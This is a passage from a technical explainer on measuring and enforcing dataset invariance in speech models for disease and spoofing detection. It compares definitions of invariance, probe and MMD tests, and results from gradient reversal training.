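Finally, a cue can be real, and so transfer to new datasets, but have little to do with the disease in question. Kopar and colleagues tested their Parkinson's classifiers on another German cohort, which also included people with dementia. Only 9 of 540 combinations of features, tasks and training corpora separated Parkinson's patients from controls with both AUC and balanced accuracy above 0.6. With 18 people in each group, random guessing gives an AUC above 0.6 about 15% of the time, so these 9 results are hardly evidence of transfer. The best classifier trained on German also gave people with dementia higher scores than their healthy controls, and couldn't distinguish people with dementia from people with Parkinson's.

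## What is dataset invariance, and how is it measured?

A model is dataset-invariant if its embeddings do not differ between corpora. Researchers can test the model on an unseen corpus, but a drop in performance isn't enough to tell what changed inside the model, so they can also compare its embeddings directly. "Do not differ" can mean three different things, and these conflict when the corpora differ in how common each class is.

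### Three definitions

Let Z be the embedding of a recording, D its corpus and Y its label. For any two corpora a and b, the definitions are:

- **Marginal invariance:** P(Z | D = a) = P(Z | D = b). Nobody can tell from an embedding which corpus the recording came from.
- **Conditional invariance:** P(Z | Y = y, D = a) = P(Z | Y = y, D = b) for every label y. Patients have the same distribution of embeddings in every corpus, and so do healthy speakers. The corpora may still differ overall because one has more patients.
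- **Stability of the predictor:** P(Y | Z = z, D = a) = P(Y | Z = z, D = b) for every z that occurs in both corpora. The same embedding means the same probability of illness everywhere. It may reveal the corpus, as long as knowing the corpus wouldn't improve the prediction.

Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020) call conditional invariance "generalized label shift" in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) aim for stability. Fairness researchers apply the same three conditions to a classifier's scores, with groups of people in place of corpora, and call them independence, separation and sufficiency.

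A useless encoder can satisfy each definition. An encoder that gives every recording the same embedding satisfies marginal and conditional invariance. An encoder whose embeddings identify the corpus satisfies stability automatically, because no embedding occurs in both corpora. Stability alone therefore doesn't rule out the base-rate shortcut. In the five depression corpora, a probe could almost always identify the source from the embedding, so there would be hardly any shared embeddings on which to test stability.

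The hum and the tremor show how the definitions differ. Suppose 50 of 100 speakers in a clinic corpus are ill, and 10 of 100 in a community corpus. The tremor is as common among ill speakers in one corpus as in the other, and the same is true of healthy speakers. The hum is associated with illness only in the clinic corpus.

| Share of speakers | Tremor, clinic | Tremor, community | Hum, clinic | Hum, community |
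|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the cue, among all | 50% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| With the cue, among the ill | 75% | 75% | 90% | 50% |
| With the cue, among the healthy | 25% | 25% | 10% | 50% |
| Ill, among those with the cue | 75% | 25% | 90% | 10% |

An embedding that contains only the tremor violates marginal invariance and one that contains only the hum satisfies it, so a researcher who required marginal invariance would reject the symptom and accept the shortcut. A researcher who required conditional invariance would correctly accept the tremor and reject the hum. Both cues violate stability, because the probability of illness given either cue depends on prevalence.

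Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that these conflicts are unavoidable. If prevalences differ, a score that satisfies both marginal and conditional invariance carries no information about the label. Only a perfect score satisfies both conditional invariance and stability, and no score satisfies both marginal invariance and stability.

Conditional invariance is usually the best of the three for detecting a disease across clinics. It gives a classifier the same sensitivity and specificity in every corpus, so a clinic can adjust for its own prevalence. In the example, a tremor triples the odds of illness in both corpora, whatever those odds were before.

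But conditional invariance can also be too strict a requirement. In Kopar and colleagues' Parkinson's corpora, the Spanish patients had lived with the diagnosis much longer than the German ones. An embedding that measures the disease well should differ between these two groups, even though they have the same label. Rubio and colleagues avoid this problem for spoofing detectors by conditioning on the traces of synthesis instead of the label, so the embeddings of fakes from different systems may differ. However, nobody can observe these traces separately from the rest of the recording.

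### The cost of marginal invariance

Suppose an embedding is marginally invariant and 52% of speakers are ill in one corpus and 11% in the other, as in the Italian and one of the Mandarin depression corpora. Any classifier that uses only this embedding marks the same share of speakers positive in both. If that share is 30%, the classifier misses at least 22 ill speakers per 100 speakers in the Italian corpus, since 52 are ill and it marks only 30, and it wrongly marks at least 19 per 100 in the Mandarin corpus. The two error rates therefore sum to at least 0.41.

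The sum can't be lower for any other q. In a corpus with prevalence p, the error rate is at least |p − q|, so

error_a + error_b ≥ |p_a − q| + |p_b − q| ≥ |p_a − p_b|

Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove this bound for groups of people in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, and point out that at least one group's error rate must be at least half the difference, which is about 0.2 here. Always answering "not depressed" gives error rates that sum to 0.63. A perfect classifier's error rates would sum to 0, but it would mark 52% of speakers positive in one corpus and 11% in the other, which marginal invariance forbids.

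A better-known bound comes from research on domain adaptation, where a model learns from labelled data in one domain and must work in another. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, show that

error_a + error_b ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_Z)²

where d_Y is the distance between the label distributions of the two domains and d_Z the distance between their embedding distributions, provided that d_Y is at least as large as d_Z. They use the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. With full invariance d_Z is 0, and for prevalences of 52% and 11% the bound comes to only 0.07. It is correct but much weaker than 0.41. Partial invariance has a simple bound as well: if the classifier's positive shares differ by g between the corpora, the errors must sum to at least |p_a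 − p_b| − g.

Arjovsky and colleagues also criticise marginal invariance, using an example with a prevalence of 50% in one domain and 90% in the other. Under marginal invariance, a classifier that is perfect in the 50% domain marks half of the speakers positive in both domains. Its accuracy in the 90% domain is therefore between 40% and 60%, depending on which speakers it marks positive. They state that this accuracy would be at most 20%, which doesn't follow from their example.

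Marginal invariance isn't sufficient even when prevalences are equal. In a counterexample by Zhao and colleagues, each recording is a single number. In domain a, the numbers lie between −1 and 0 and the upper half are positive. In domain b, they lie between 1 and 2 and the lower half are positive. The rule "positive between −½ and 1½" classifies every recording correctly. An encoder that adds 1 to the numbers in a and subtracts 1 from those in b makes the two distributions identical. But each encoded number then has opposite labels in the two domains, so any classifier's error rates on the two domains sum to 1.

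Conditional invariance does better because it compares speakers with the same diagnosis across corpora. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that, under conditional invariance, a classifier's error rates in the two corpora sum to at most twice its error rate on its worst class. A classifier that uses only the tremor is wrong for 25% of ill and 25% of healthy speakers, so its error rates in the two corpora can't sum to more than 50%, whatever the prevalence of illness in each.

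Smola and Smola's bound covers approximate invariance of both kinds. For a yes-or-no decision, it reads

(true-positive rate − false-positive rate) · |p_a − p_b| ≤ selection gap + error gap

The selection gap is the difference between the corpora in the share marked positive, and the error gap is the larger of the differences in true-positive and false-positive rate. For a detector that is right for 75% of ill and 75% of healthy speakers, the left-hand side is 0.5 × 0.41 = 0.205. If its error rates are the same in both corpora, the shares it marks positive must differ by about 20 percentage points, so a difference of that size is not a fault that training should remove.

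### Probes and the proxy A-distance

To measure invariance, researchers can run the dataset-classification test on embeddings, with a newly trained probe and speakers it hasn't seen.

Research on domain adaptation often converts the probe's error rate e into a distance. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) trains either a linear classifier or a small neural network on one part of the data, measures e on the other part and computes

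proxy A-distance = 2(1 − 2e)

The distance is 0 if the probe does no better than chance and 2 if it is always right. The formula weights both corpora equally, so if their sizes differ, e should be the average of their two error rates. The distance adds no information to the error rate. As *The Data Representativeness Criterion* (2020) points out, it also has no natural threshold below which two datasets count as similar.

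In the example, the best probe given only the tremor assigns speakers with a tremor to the clinic corpus. It is right for 50% of clinic speakers and 70% of community speakers, so e is 0.4 and the distance is 0.4. A probe given only the hum gets a distance of 0. Testing only ill speakers reverses this. The tremor probe has a distance of 0, while the hum probe is right for 90% of ill clinic speakers and 50% of ill community speakers, so e is 0.3 and the distance is 0.8. Testing conditional invariance therefore only requires running the same probe separately within each label.

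The overall probe is still useful if researchers compare its accuracy with the right baseline. Under conditional invariance, an embedding can reveal the corpus only through the label. For two corpora with prevalences p_a and p_b, the probe's average accuracy therefore can't exceed (1 + |p_a − p_b|)/2, or about 70% for prevalences of 52% and 11%. A higher accuracy rules out conditional invariance as well. For the five depression corpora, someone who knew only each speaker's diagnosis could name the right corpus at most 32% of the time, by assigning all depressed speakers to Androids-Read and all others to EATD. The probes of Polak and colleagues reached at least 97.5%, so prevalence explains little of their accuracy.

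Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, use probe accuracy as a significance test and derive its power, the probability that it detects a real difference. If the probe's true accuracy is 0.5 + g and the test set has n speakers, the power at the 5% level is approximately

Φ((g√n − 0.82) / √(0.25 − g²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a probe with a true accuracy of 60%, this gives 41% with 50 test speakers and 89% with 200. A study with 50 test speakers would therefore miss such a difference more often than not.

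### Maximum mean discrepancy

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two sets of embeddings without training a classifier. It uses a kernel k(u, v), a measure of how similar two embeddings are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, which is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. In the notation of *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021), with X and X′ drawn at random from one corpus and Y and Y′ from the other,

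MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2 E[k(X, Y)]

Here Y is an embedding, not a label. The first two terms are the average similarity within each corpus, and the last is twice the average similarity between them. If the distributions are identical, pairs from different corpora are on average as similar as pairs from the same corpus, and MMD² is 0. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD² is 0 only if the distributions are identical.

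For a cue that is either present or absent, the kernel can be 1 if two speakers both have it or both lack it, and 0 otherwise. For the tremor among all speakers, the average similarity is 0.50 within the clinic corpus, 0.58 within the community corpus and 0.50 between them, so MMD² is 0.50 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08. For the hum among ill speakers, MMD² is 0.82 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.32.

MMD² values mean little by themselves, and *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) warns that they are not comparable across kernels. They also depend on the width of the Gaussian kernel, which researchers often set to the median distance between all pairs of embeddings. If the width is fixed, an encoder can reduce MMD² to almost zero by making all its embeddings smaller, without removing any information. Using the median distance prevents this because the width shrinks along with the embeddings.

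### Permutation tests

A permutation test shows whether MMD² or a probe's accuracy is larger than expected by chance. The researcher shuffles the corpus names among the speakers, recalculates the result and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a result at least as large as the real one. To test conditional invariance, the researcher shuffles the corpus names only among speakers with the same label. In their experiment, Polak and colleagues instead shuffled the diagnoses within each corpus and kept the corpus names fixed.

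In the example, 50 of the 60 ill speakers have the hum and 10 do not. Five of those 10 are in the community corpus, which has only 10 ill speakers. Shuffling the corpus names among the 60 produces a difference this large 0.8% of the time, so even this small group is enough to reject conditional invariance for the hum. The shuffling has to move whole speakers, not single clips. If the probe accuracy comes from cross-validation, each shuffle also requires retraining the probes.

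*General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) describes a test that can be used for stability, in which a classifier predicts the corpus from the embedding Z and the label Y. The test weights the recordings from one corpus so that their embeddings have the same distribution as those from the other. If the embeddings are stable, meaning P(Y | Z) is the same in both corpora, the weighted accuracy is 50% for any classifier. When the embeddings barely overlap, a few recordings get enormous weights and the result is unreliable, so this test would be of little use for the five depression corpora.

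### Why a probe can fail to find the corpus

A probe that identifies the dataset no better than chance may be too weak. Zhao and colleagues note that if the probe can only give every recording the same answer, the measured distance is 0 for any two datasets. A linear probe can also miss strong cues. Suppose two numbers in the embedding always have the same sign in one corpus and opposite signs in the other, with both signs equally common. A logistic regression would do no better than guessing, but a small neural network could identify the corpus of every recording.

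More flexible probes need more training data, which leaves fewer speakers for the test. Lopez-Paz and Oquab used a nearest-neighbour classifier and a network with one hidden layer of 20 units, and more flexible versions did not significantly improve results in their experiments. It makes sense to run both a linear probe and a small network, and to correct the significance level for running two tests.

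Another mistake is to measure invariance by the accuracy of the corpus classifier used in training. Gradient reversal trains the encoder to make this classifier, the adversary, fail. Chance accuracy shows only that this particular classifier cannot identify the corpus, and it may be too simple or may not have adapted to the changing embeddings. Zhao and Gordon similarly note that such training achieves only approximate invariance because the adversary has limited capacity. A new probe, trained from scratch on the frozen embeddings, may still identify the corpus easily.

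A t-SNE plot can hide a difference between corpora that is spread over many dimensions, though many papers cite overlapping colours in a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings as evidence of invariance. t-SNE places recordings close together if they are neighbours in the original space. Suppose two corpora differ by a tenth of a standard deviation in each of 768 independent dimensions. The best possible probe would identify a recording's corpus correctly 92% of the time. But the shift changes the distance between two recordings by much less than random variation does, so the plot would probably show the corpora thoroughly mixed. A plot also has no p-value or baseline.

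### Embeddings, scores and error rates

If embeddings are invariant, everything computed from them is invariant in the same marginal or conditional sense. A classifier's scores can also be invariant when the embeddings aren't, because the classifier can ignore the part of the embedding that identifies the corpus. Someone who only uses that classifier can therefore test its scores, but someone who publishes an encoder for others to build on has more reason to care about the embeddings.

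The same tests apply to scores, but with one number per speaker instead of hundreds. If the distribution of scores within each label is the same in two corpora, the true-positive and false-positive rates are equal at every threshold. Matching error rates at a single threshold are weaker evidence, since the rates may differ at other thresholds. Smola and Smola prove more generally that two different distributions can match on any finite list of comparisons and still differ on another.

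Lower probe accuracy doesn't imply better error rates. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026), on steering the representations of speech models, draws this distinction in its title. *Evaluating Pre-trained Speech Encoders for Spontaneous Speech Detection* (2026) used a probe to identify which Indian language was spoken in a recording, and correlated the probe's recall for each language with accuracy at detecting spontaneous speech. With wav2vec 2.0, languages that were easier to identify tended to have lower detection accuracy. This doesn't show that removing language information would improve detection, because unusual recordings in one language could make it both easy to identify and hard to classify as spontaneous or not.

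### A test protocol

The following procedure tests conditional invariance for a pair of corpora. With more than two, it can be repeated for each pair.

1. Freeze the model and compute one average embedding and one average score per speaker, using only speakers who were absent from all of its training, including the adversary's.
2. Divide these speakers into a training and a test part for the probes, keeping the mix of corpora and labels the same in both. If there are too few speakers, use cross-validation.
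3. Within each label, train a linear probe and a small network to predict the corpus. Report the average of the two corpora's accuracies, for which chance is 50%, with a confidence interval and a p-value from shuffling corpus names within the label. MMD² with the same shuffling is a useful second check.
4. Check that the probes can succeed. Run them on the embeddings from before any training for invariance, and again after adding a faint known noise to one corpus.
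5. Run the same tests on the scores, and compare the true-positive and false-positive rates of the two corpora at a threshold fixed in advance.
6. Report the classifier's AUC within each corpus, where chance is 0.5, so that an encoder that has discarded everything doesn't pass as a success.

The healthy speakers are often the most informative group. MPDD-Young has only 10 depressed speakers, too few for a convincing null result, but it has 78 healthy speakers to compare with the 54 in Androids-Read. If a probe can tell which dataset these healthy speakers come from, the embeddings are not conditionally invariant, regardless of the result for depressed speakers.

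| Outcome | What one may conclude |
|---|---|
| Probe beats chance within a label | The embeddings contain information about the corpus beyond the label. The classifier may or may not use it. |
| Probe is at chance, but also fails the check in step 4 | Nothing about invariance. |
| Probe is at chance and passes the check | Any remaining difference is probably smaller than the ones the probe detected in the check. The confidence interval shows how much accuracy above chance remains possible. |
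| Embeddings differ within a label, but scores show no difference | This classifier shows no sign of depending on the corpus. Another one trained on the same embeddings might. |
| Scores differ within a label | The classifier responds to something that differs between the corpora, which could be the channel, the language or the severity of the disease. |
| No differences, AUC near 0.5 in each corpus | The model may be invariant only because it has lost the information about the label. |
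| No differences, AUC well above 0.5 in each corpus | The model works equally well in these corpora, as far as the sample can show. |

Even the last outcome doesn't rule out an artefact that both corpora share, like the lower signal-to-noise ratio of dysarthric speakers' recordings in TORGO and UASpeech. An artefact that is equally strong in both corpora satisfies conditional invariance just as a real symptom would.

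## Does training a model to forget the dataset help?

Training a model to forget the dataset has reduced errors in some speech experiments and increased them in others. The usual method, gradient reversal, trains an encoder so that a classifier fails to identify the corpus from its embeddings. Weak reversal has helped spoofing detectors trained on several corpora, but in other tasks it has often done no better than ordinary training on varied recordings.

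### How gradient reversal works

Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, introduced the method for images, and *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* later gave it its common name. The network has an encoder and two small classifiers, or heads, that both receive the encoder's embedding. The task head predicts the label and the corpus head predicts the source dataset. A head's loss is low when it gives the correct answer a high probability. The encoder and the task head minimise

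E = L_task − λ L_corpus

while the corpus head minimises L_corpus. The best encoder for this objective lets the task head succeed and makes the corpus head fail, and λ sets how much that failure counts. With a learning rate μ, each training step changes the parameters θ as follows:

- encoder: θ_e ← θ_e − μ (∂L_task/∂θ_e − λ ∂L_corpus/∂θ_e)
- task head: θ_t ← θ_t − μ ∂L_task/∂θ_t
- corpus head: θ_c ← θ_c − μ ∂L_corpus/∂θ_c

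Only the minus sign before λ is unusual. With a plus sign, this would be multitask learning, which trains the encoder to help both heads. Ganin and Lempitsky get the minus sign by adding a layer between the encoder and the corpus head that leaves the embedding unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ in the backward pass.

Suppose a spoofing detector trains on ASVspoof 2019 and ASVspoof 5, and its embedding is a single number z. The input is a fake clip from ASVspoof 5, and λ is 0.5.

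1. The encoder produces z = 0.7. From this, the corpus head gives ASVspoof 5 a probability of 80%.
2. The corpus head adjusts its own weights to raise the 80%.
3. The gradient of the corpus loss with respect to z is −0.40, so a higher z would make the corpus easier to recognise. The reversal layer turns −0.40 into +0.20, which pushes z down.
4. The task head sends back its own gradient, say −0.30, because a higher z would help it recognise the fake.
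5. The two gradients add up to −0.10, so the encoder changes its weights to raise z slightly.

With λ = 1, the sum would be +0.10, and z would fall even though raising it would reduce the task loss. Strong reversal can therefore remove a cue needed for the task if that cue also helps to identify the corpus.

Early in training the corpus head has learned little and its gradients are mostly noise, so Ganin and Lempitsky raise λ gradually:

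λ = 2 / (1 + exp(−10p)) − 1

where p is the share of training completed. λ is 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 halfway through.

The corpus head doesn't need task labels, so the method can also use unlabelled recordings from the place where the model will be used. In one of the original experiments, the network learned from labelled digits on plain backgrounds and unlabelled digits on photographic ones. Reversal raised its accuracy on the photographic backgrounds from 57% to 81%, while training with labels for those images gave 99%. The method failed to adapt a network from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers.

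### Early results in speech recognition

Speech recognition researchers tried the method soon afterwards, with noise conditions or speakers in place of corpora. In *Adversarial Multi-task Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Robust Speech Recognition* (2016), Shinohara trained the second head to identify 17 noise conditions. The word error rate fell from 7.84% to 7.68% on average. It fell for all four kinds of noise in the training data but rose for three of the eight new kinds.

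Serdyuk, Audhkhasi and colleagues varied the number of kinds of noise in the training data (*Invariant Representations for Noisy Speech Recognition*, 2016). With one kind, training for invariance lowered the word error rate from 18.1% to 16.4%. With all six, it made no difference (12.6% either way). Adding the other five kinds of noise helped considerably more than training for invariance.

In *To Reverse the Gradient or Not* (2018), Adi, Zeghidour and colleagues compared gradient reversal with multitask learning, using a second head that predicts the speaker. Reversal trains the encoder to remove speaker information and multitask learning trains it to keep that information, yet both gave test error rates between 5.6% and 5.9%, compared with 5.9% for ordinary training. On the development data, both were slightly worse than ordinary training. Adi and colleagues suggest that both act as regularisation,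 meaning that any added constraint makes the network fit its training data less closely. An improvement after gradient reversal is therefore weak evidence that invariance caused it.

### Spoofing detectors trained on several corpora

In *Enhancing Multi-Corpus Training in SSL-Based Anti-Spoofing Models*, Dao, Matrouf and colleagues (2026) applied gradient reversal to actual corpora. They retrained the encoder XLS-R as a spoofing detector on ASVspoof 5, on ASVspoof 2019, on both together, and on those two plus Fake-or-Real. They trimmed the silence at the start and end of the training recordings. The table gives equal error rates in percent. The ASVspoof 2021 columns show results for the hidden subsets without non-speech segments, from the main (LA) and deepfake (DF) tasks. The strength multiplies λ.

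| Training corpora | Reversal strength | In-the-Wild | ASVspoof 5 | 2021 LA | 2021 DF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | none | 4.31 | 4.64 | 12.14 | 8.58 | 7.41 |
| ASVspoof 2019 | none | 2.67 | 12.68 | 9.33 | 7.27 | 7.98 |
| Both | none | 2.27 | 8.72 | 7.57 | 5.91 | 6.11 |
| Both | 0.1 | 2.04 | 7.97 | 5.22 | 4.29 | 4.88 |
| All three | none | 2.33 | 8.36 | 6.80 | 4.44 | 5.48 |
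| All three | 0.1 | 1.86 | 7.95 | 5.40 | 3.58 | 4.69 |
| All three | 0.5 | 2.31 | 9.10 | 6.28 | 4.04 | 5.43 |

Adding ASVspoof 2019 to the training data raised the error rate on ASVspoof 5 from 4.64% to 8.72%, although it lowered the error rates on the other three test sets. Dao and colleagues suspect that biases specific to each dataset caused the increase. Weak reversal then lowered the error rate on all four test sets and cut the average by a fifth, but on ASVspoof 5 it removed only 0.75 points of the 4.08-point increase.

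With the stronger setting, a t-SNE plot of the embeddings no longer showed clusters by corpus, but the average error rate was 5.43%, almost the same as without reversal. The weaker setting lowered the error rate to 4.69%, even though the clusters were still visible. Dao and colleagues suggest that strong reversal also suppresses information about the type of attack. These results conflict with Ganin and Lempitsky's observation that adaptation tends to work better when the corpus head's error is high.

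It's unclear why weak reversal helped. The model may have relied less on corpus-specific cues, or reversal may simply have acted as regularisation. The study compares reversal only with training without a corpus head, so it can't separate these explanations. Training with randomly assigned corpus labels would help to do so. The study also doesn't report how much the results vary between training runs.

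None of the four test sets is an entirely new corpus. The ASVspoof sets belong to the same series as the training data, and Dao and colleagues also used In-the-Wild as their validation set. They applied reversal to only one of their three detector designs, the one that had done best without it.

### Forgetting the corpus or learning it

If corpora differ in how fakes sound, a detector might do better by learning those differences. *Leveraging Gradient Reversal Loss and Multitask Learning for Datasets-Aware Audio Deepfake Detection* (Liang, Thebaud and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with forgetting the corpus, using 12 training corpora with 4.9 million recordings. One detector used gradient reversal on the corpus name. The other used multitask learning, with a second head that predicted corpus and label together, for example "Fake-or-Real, genuine". Both started from XLS-R and gave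 the second head's loss a weight of 0.1.

Liang and colleagues report results for 14 test sets. Seven come from corpora that also contributed training data. Two come from ASVspoof 2021, which reuses the synthesis systems of ASVspoof 2019, one of the training corpora. The other five come from In-the-Wild and two Chinese challenges, ADD 2022 and ADD 2023, none of which contributed training data. The table averages the equal error rates within each group. The pooled rate in the last row is a single error rate computed from the combined scores of all the test sets.

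| Test sets | Baseline | Multitask | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven from training corpora | 6.03 | 4.55 | 6.36 |
| Two from ASVspoof 2021 | 8.10 | 5.51 | 9.38 |
| Five from other corpora | 14.87 | 14.49 | 13.61 |
| Average of all 14 | 9.48 | 8.24 | 9.38 |
| Pooled | 12.60 | 13.05 | 11.93 |

Multitask learning had the best average, mostly because of its results on familiar corpora and ASVspoof 2021. Reversal barely changed the average and did worse than the baseline on seven of the 14 sets. On Fake-or-Real, for instance, its error rate was 4.58%, against 1.43% for the baseline and 0.06% for multitask learning. But reversal was best overall on the five sets from other corpora. This is consistent with multitask learning exploiting features of the training corpora and reversal suppressing them. The evidence is thin, though, because four of the five sets come from the ADD challenges, and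 reversal did worse than the baseline on two of those.

Learning to identify the corpus doesn't by itself explain the multitask gain. When the second head predicted only the corpus, the average error rate was 10.14%, worse than the baseline. The combined target also makes the network separate genuine from fake speech within each corpus, which gives it more training on the main task. Some of what the network learns this way could be shortcuts that also work on test recordings from the same corpora.

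The corpus-only version also had an error rate of 3.07% on In-the-Wild, compared with 3.06% with reversal and 5.21% for the baseline. Training the model to learn the corpus thus helped about as much on In-the-Wild as training it to forget the corpus, much as in Adi and colleagues' experiment.

The choice of what to forget also matters. When Liang and colleagues reversed the gradient of a head that predicted the language, the average error rate rose to 11.19%. They had to use a program to guess the languages because many corpora don't document them. They acknowledge that they tested only one detector design, so the ranking of the methods may not hold for others.

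### Why the average and the pooled error rate disagree

The average equal error rate uses a separate threshold for each test set, while the pooled rate uses one threshold for all of them. A detector can rank recordings well within every set and still do badly on the pooled data if its scores are generally higher in some sets than in others.

Suppose there are two test sets of equal size, each half genuine and half fake, and all scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The table compares a detector whose scores depend on the corpus with one whose scores don't.

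| | Corpus-dependent scores | Aligned scores |
|---|---|---|
| Set A, mean for genuine and fake | 3 and 1 | 0.9 and −0.9 |
| Set B, mean for genuine and fake | 1 and −1 | 0.9 and −0.9 |
| Average equal error rate | 15.9% | 18.4% |
| Pooled equal error rate | 26.1% | 18.4% |

The corpus-dependent detector separates the classes better within each set, with a threshold of 2 for set A and 0 for set B. On the pooled data, the best single threshold is 1, which rejects half the genuine speech in set B and accepts half the fakes in set A.

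Liang and colleagues think reversal lowered the pooled error rate by making scores more consistent across corpora. This is plausible, since the detector's scores can depend less on the corpus when the embedding contains less information about it. But pooling also gives large test sets more weight, so reversal could have lowered the pooled rate just by improving results on those sets. Recomputing the pooled rate with equal weight for every set would show which explanation is right. The average and pooled error rates can also rank systems differently without reversal. Of the two best open systems in Liang and colleagues' comparison, one has the lower average (5.78% against 5.92%) and the other has the lower pooled rate (9.52% against 10.88%).

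The pooled rate is more relevant to someone running a detector on recordings of unknown origin, because it uses one threshold for all sources instead of a separate one for each. But like any equal error rate, it doesn't measure how well a threshold fixed in advance would work.

### Familiar and new corpora in language identification

Earlier work in language identification also compared familiar and new corpora. Dey, Sahidullah and Saha (2023), in *Cross-Corpora Spoken Language Identification with Domain Diversification and Generalization*, returned to the Indian-language corpora IIITH, LDC and KGP. They always trained on one corpus, so a head trained to predict the corpus would have had only one possible answer. Instead they altered the recordings in seven ways, such as adding noise or simulating a room, and trained the second head to identify the type of alteration. The table gives equal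 error rates in percent, averaged over the three tests within a corpus and the six transfers between corpora.

| Training | Same corpus | Other corpora |
|---|---|---|
| Original recordings only | 14.7 | 41.7 |
| With altered recordings | 12.3 | 39.9 |
| With altered recordings and multitask learning | 12.7 | 38.9 |
| With altered recordings and gradient reversal | 13.2 | 38.1 |

Dey and colleagues conclude that learning the type of alteration is better for familiar corpora and forgetting it is better for new ones. The averages support this, but most of the improvement over the original training data comes from adding the altered recordings. Adding them without either method works better than both methods on familiar corpora and on three of the six transfers to new ones. Reversal's average advantage over only adding the recordings on new corpora comes entirely from the transfer from IIITH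 to KGP, where the error rate fell from 38.9% to 28.3%. The KGP test set has only 60 three-second excerpts per language, so this could partly be luck. Reversal did have the lowest error rate of the methods for forgetting or learning the alteration on a fourth corpus, VoxLingua107, which the team hadn't used during development.

More recent results are less favourable to gradient reversal. Derrida and colleagues trained on three of four acoustic conditions and tested on the one left out, giving each method the same number of tuning attempts. Average accuracy was 85.8% with ordinary training, 85.8% with a penalty on the maximum mean discrepancy between conditions, and 86.4% with gradient reversal. They also tested their 126-language system on read speech processed with a codec absent from training. Training on three conditions instead of clean speech alone raised accuracy from 61.8% to 68.7%.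 With reversal added, it was 68.6%.

They conclude that variety in the training data matters more than enforcing invariance. But the acoustic conditions in their data didn't predict the language, so the result doesn't show whether gradient reversal can remove a shortcut.

### When the corpus predicts the label

When the corpus predicts the label, training a model to forget the corpus can also remove information about the label. One of Liang and colleagues' training corpora, LibriSpeech, contains only genuine speech, while 86% of all their training recordings are fake. An encoder can make LibriSpeech harder to recognise by making genuine speech look more like fake speech. If an encoder were completely invariant between an all-genuine corpus and one with 10% genuine speech, a detector using its output would have error rates on the two that sum to at least 90%. A low λ avoids this extreme, but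 forgetting the corpus still conflicts with detecting fake speech.

Liang and colleagues used only the corpus name for reversal because they feared that a combined corpus-and-label target would remove cues to spoofing. But the corpus name can also contain such cues, since the share of fake speech differs between corpora. Training separate corpus heads for genuine and fake speech would better match conditional invariance. Each head would be trained on only one label, so it couldn't use the share of fakes to identify the corpus. This wouldn't work for LibriSpeech, which has no fakes to compare with those of other corpora.

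A related method gives the corpus head the task head's predictions along with the embedding. *Discriminator-free adversarial domain adaptation for robust speech classification* (Kaloga and Kodrasi, 2026) compared this method with ordinary gradient reversal for emotion recognition. The models were trained on labelled recordings from one corpus and unlabelled recordings from the corpus they were tested on. The table gives the average change in recall over the emotions, in percentage points, compared with no adaptation.

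| Method | Six transfers within English | Twelve transfers between languages | Added noise, seven corpora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient reversal | −0.1 | −8.2 | −1.2 |
| Reversal with predictions | +2.1 | −0.2 | +2.0 |
| No corpus head | +7.3 | +5.0 | +4.0 |

Ordinary reversal reduced recall in ten of the twelve transfers between languages, by up to 25.6 points. Including the predictions prevented most of the average drop in recall. Reversal can also help in this setting. It raised accuracy at detecting Parkinson's disease in noisy speech from 62.1% to 72.3%, and a related adversarial method helped with infant cries.

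The method in the last row uses the task head as the adversary. It measures how confident the predictions are and how evenly they cover the classes. The task head learns to widen the difference in this measure between the two corpora, while the encoder learns to narrow it. The method worked best on average, but because it rewards varied predictions on the new corpus, it might produce too many positive results in a screening programme where few people are ill.

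### Unstable training

Kaloga and Kodrasi wanted to avoid a corpus head partly because it is difficult to train. In the example with z, the gradient is proportional to the probability that the corpus head assigns to the wrong corpus. That probability is 0.2 if the head assigns 80% to the right corpus, but only 0.001 if it assigns 99.9%. The encoder therefore gets almost no gradient towards invariance when the corpora are easiest to recognise. Serdyuk and colleagues instead trained the encoder to raise the probability of the wrong answer, which gives a strong gradient here. Ganin and Lempitsky had tried a similar change without a significant improvement.

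The gradient can also be too large. *Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS* (2020) describes how a single outlier can destabilise training and how limiting the size of the gradient can remedy this. Adi and colleagues found that their network could diverge if gradient reversal began immediately, so they first trained it without reversal, then trained only the speaker head, and finally trained everything together.

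The second head can also be too weak. *SISER* (2026), on emotion recognition, argues that earlier work left some speaker information in the embedding because its speaker classifiers were too shallow to detect it. It also points out that reversal rewards the encoder whenever the head is wrong, even if the head's errors still reveal the label. With two corpora, for example, swapping the answers of a head that is always wrong identifies the corpus perfectly. *SISER* therefore uses a stronger classifier and trains the encoder until that classifier gives every speaker the same probability.

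Choosing λ is hard without labels from the new corpus. Kaloga and Kodrasi chose the strength of adaptation using only labelled recordings from the original corpus, as anyone without labels for the new one would have to. Those recordings can show that reversal has hurt performance on the main task, but not whether it helps on the new corpus.

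## Can the cue be removed from the data?

Processing existing recordings can weaken a cue, but it rarely removes the cue completely and may add a new one. Collecting the data so that recording conditions are unrelated to the label is more reliable.

### Recording every class in the same way

The conditions don't have to be identical for everyone, but they have to be equally common in every class:

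P(room, device | patient) = P(room, device | healthy)

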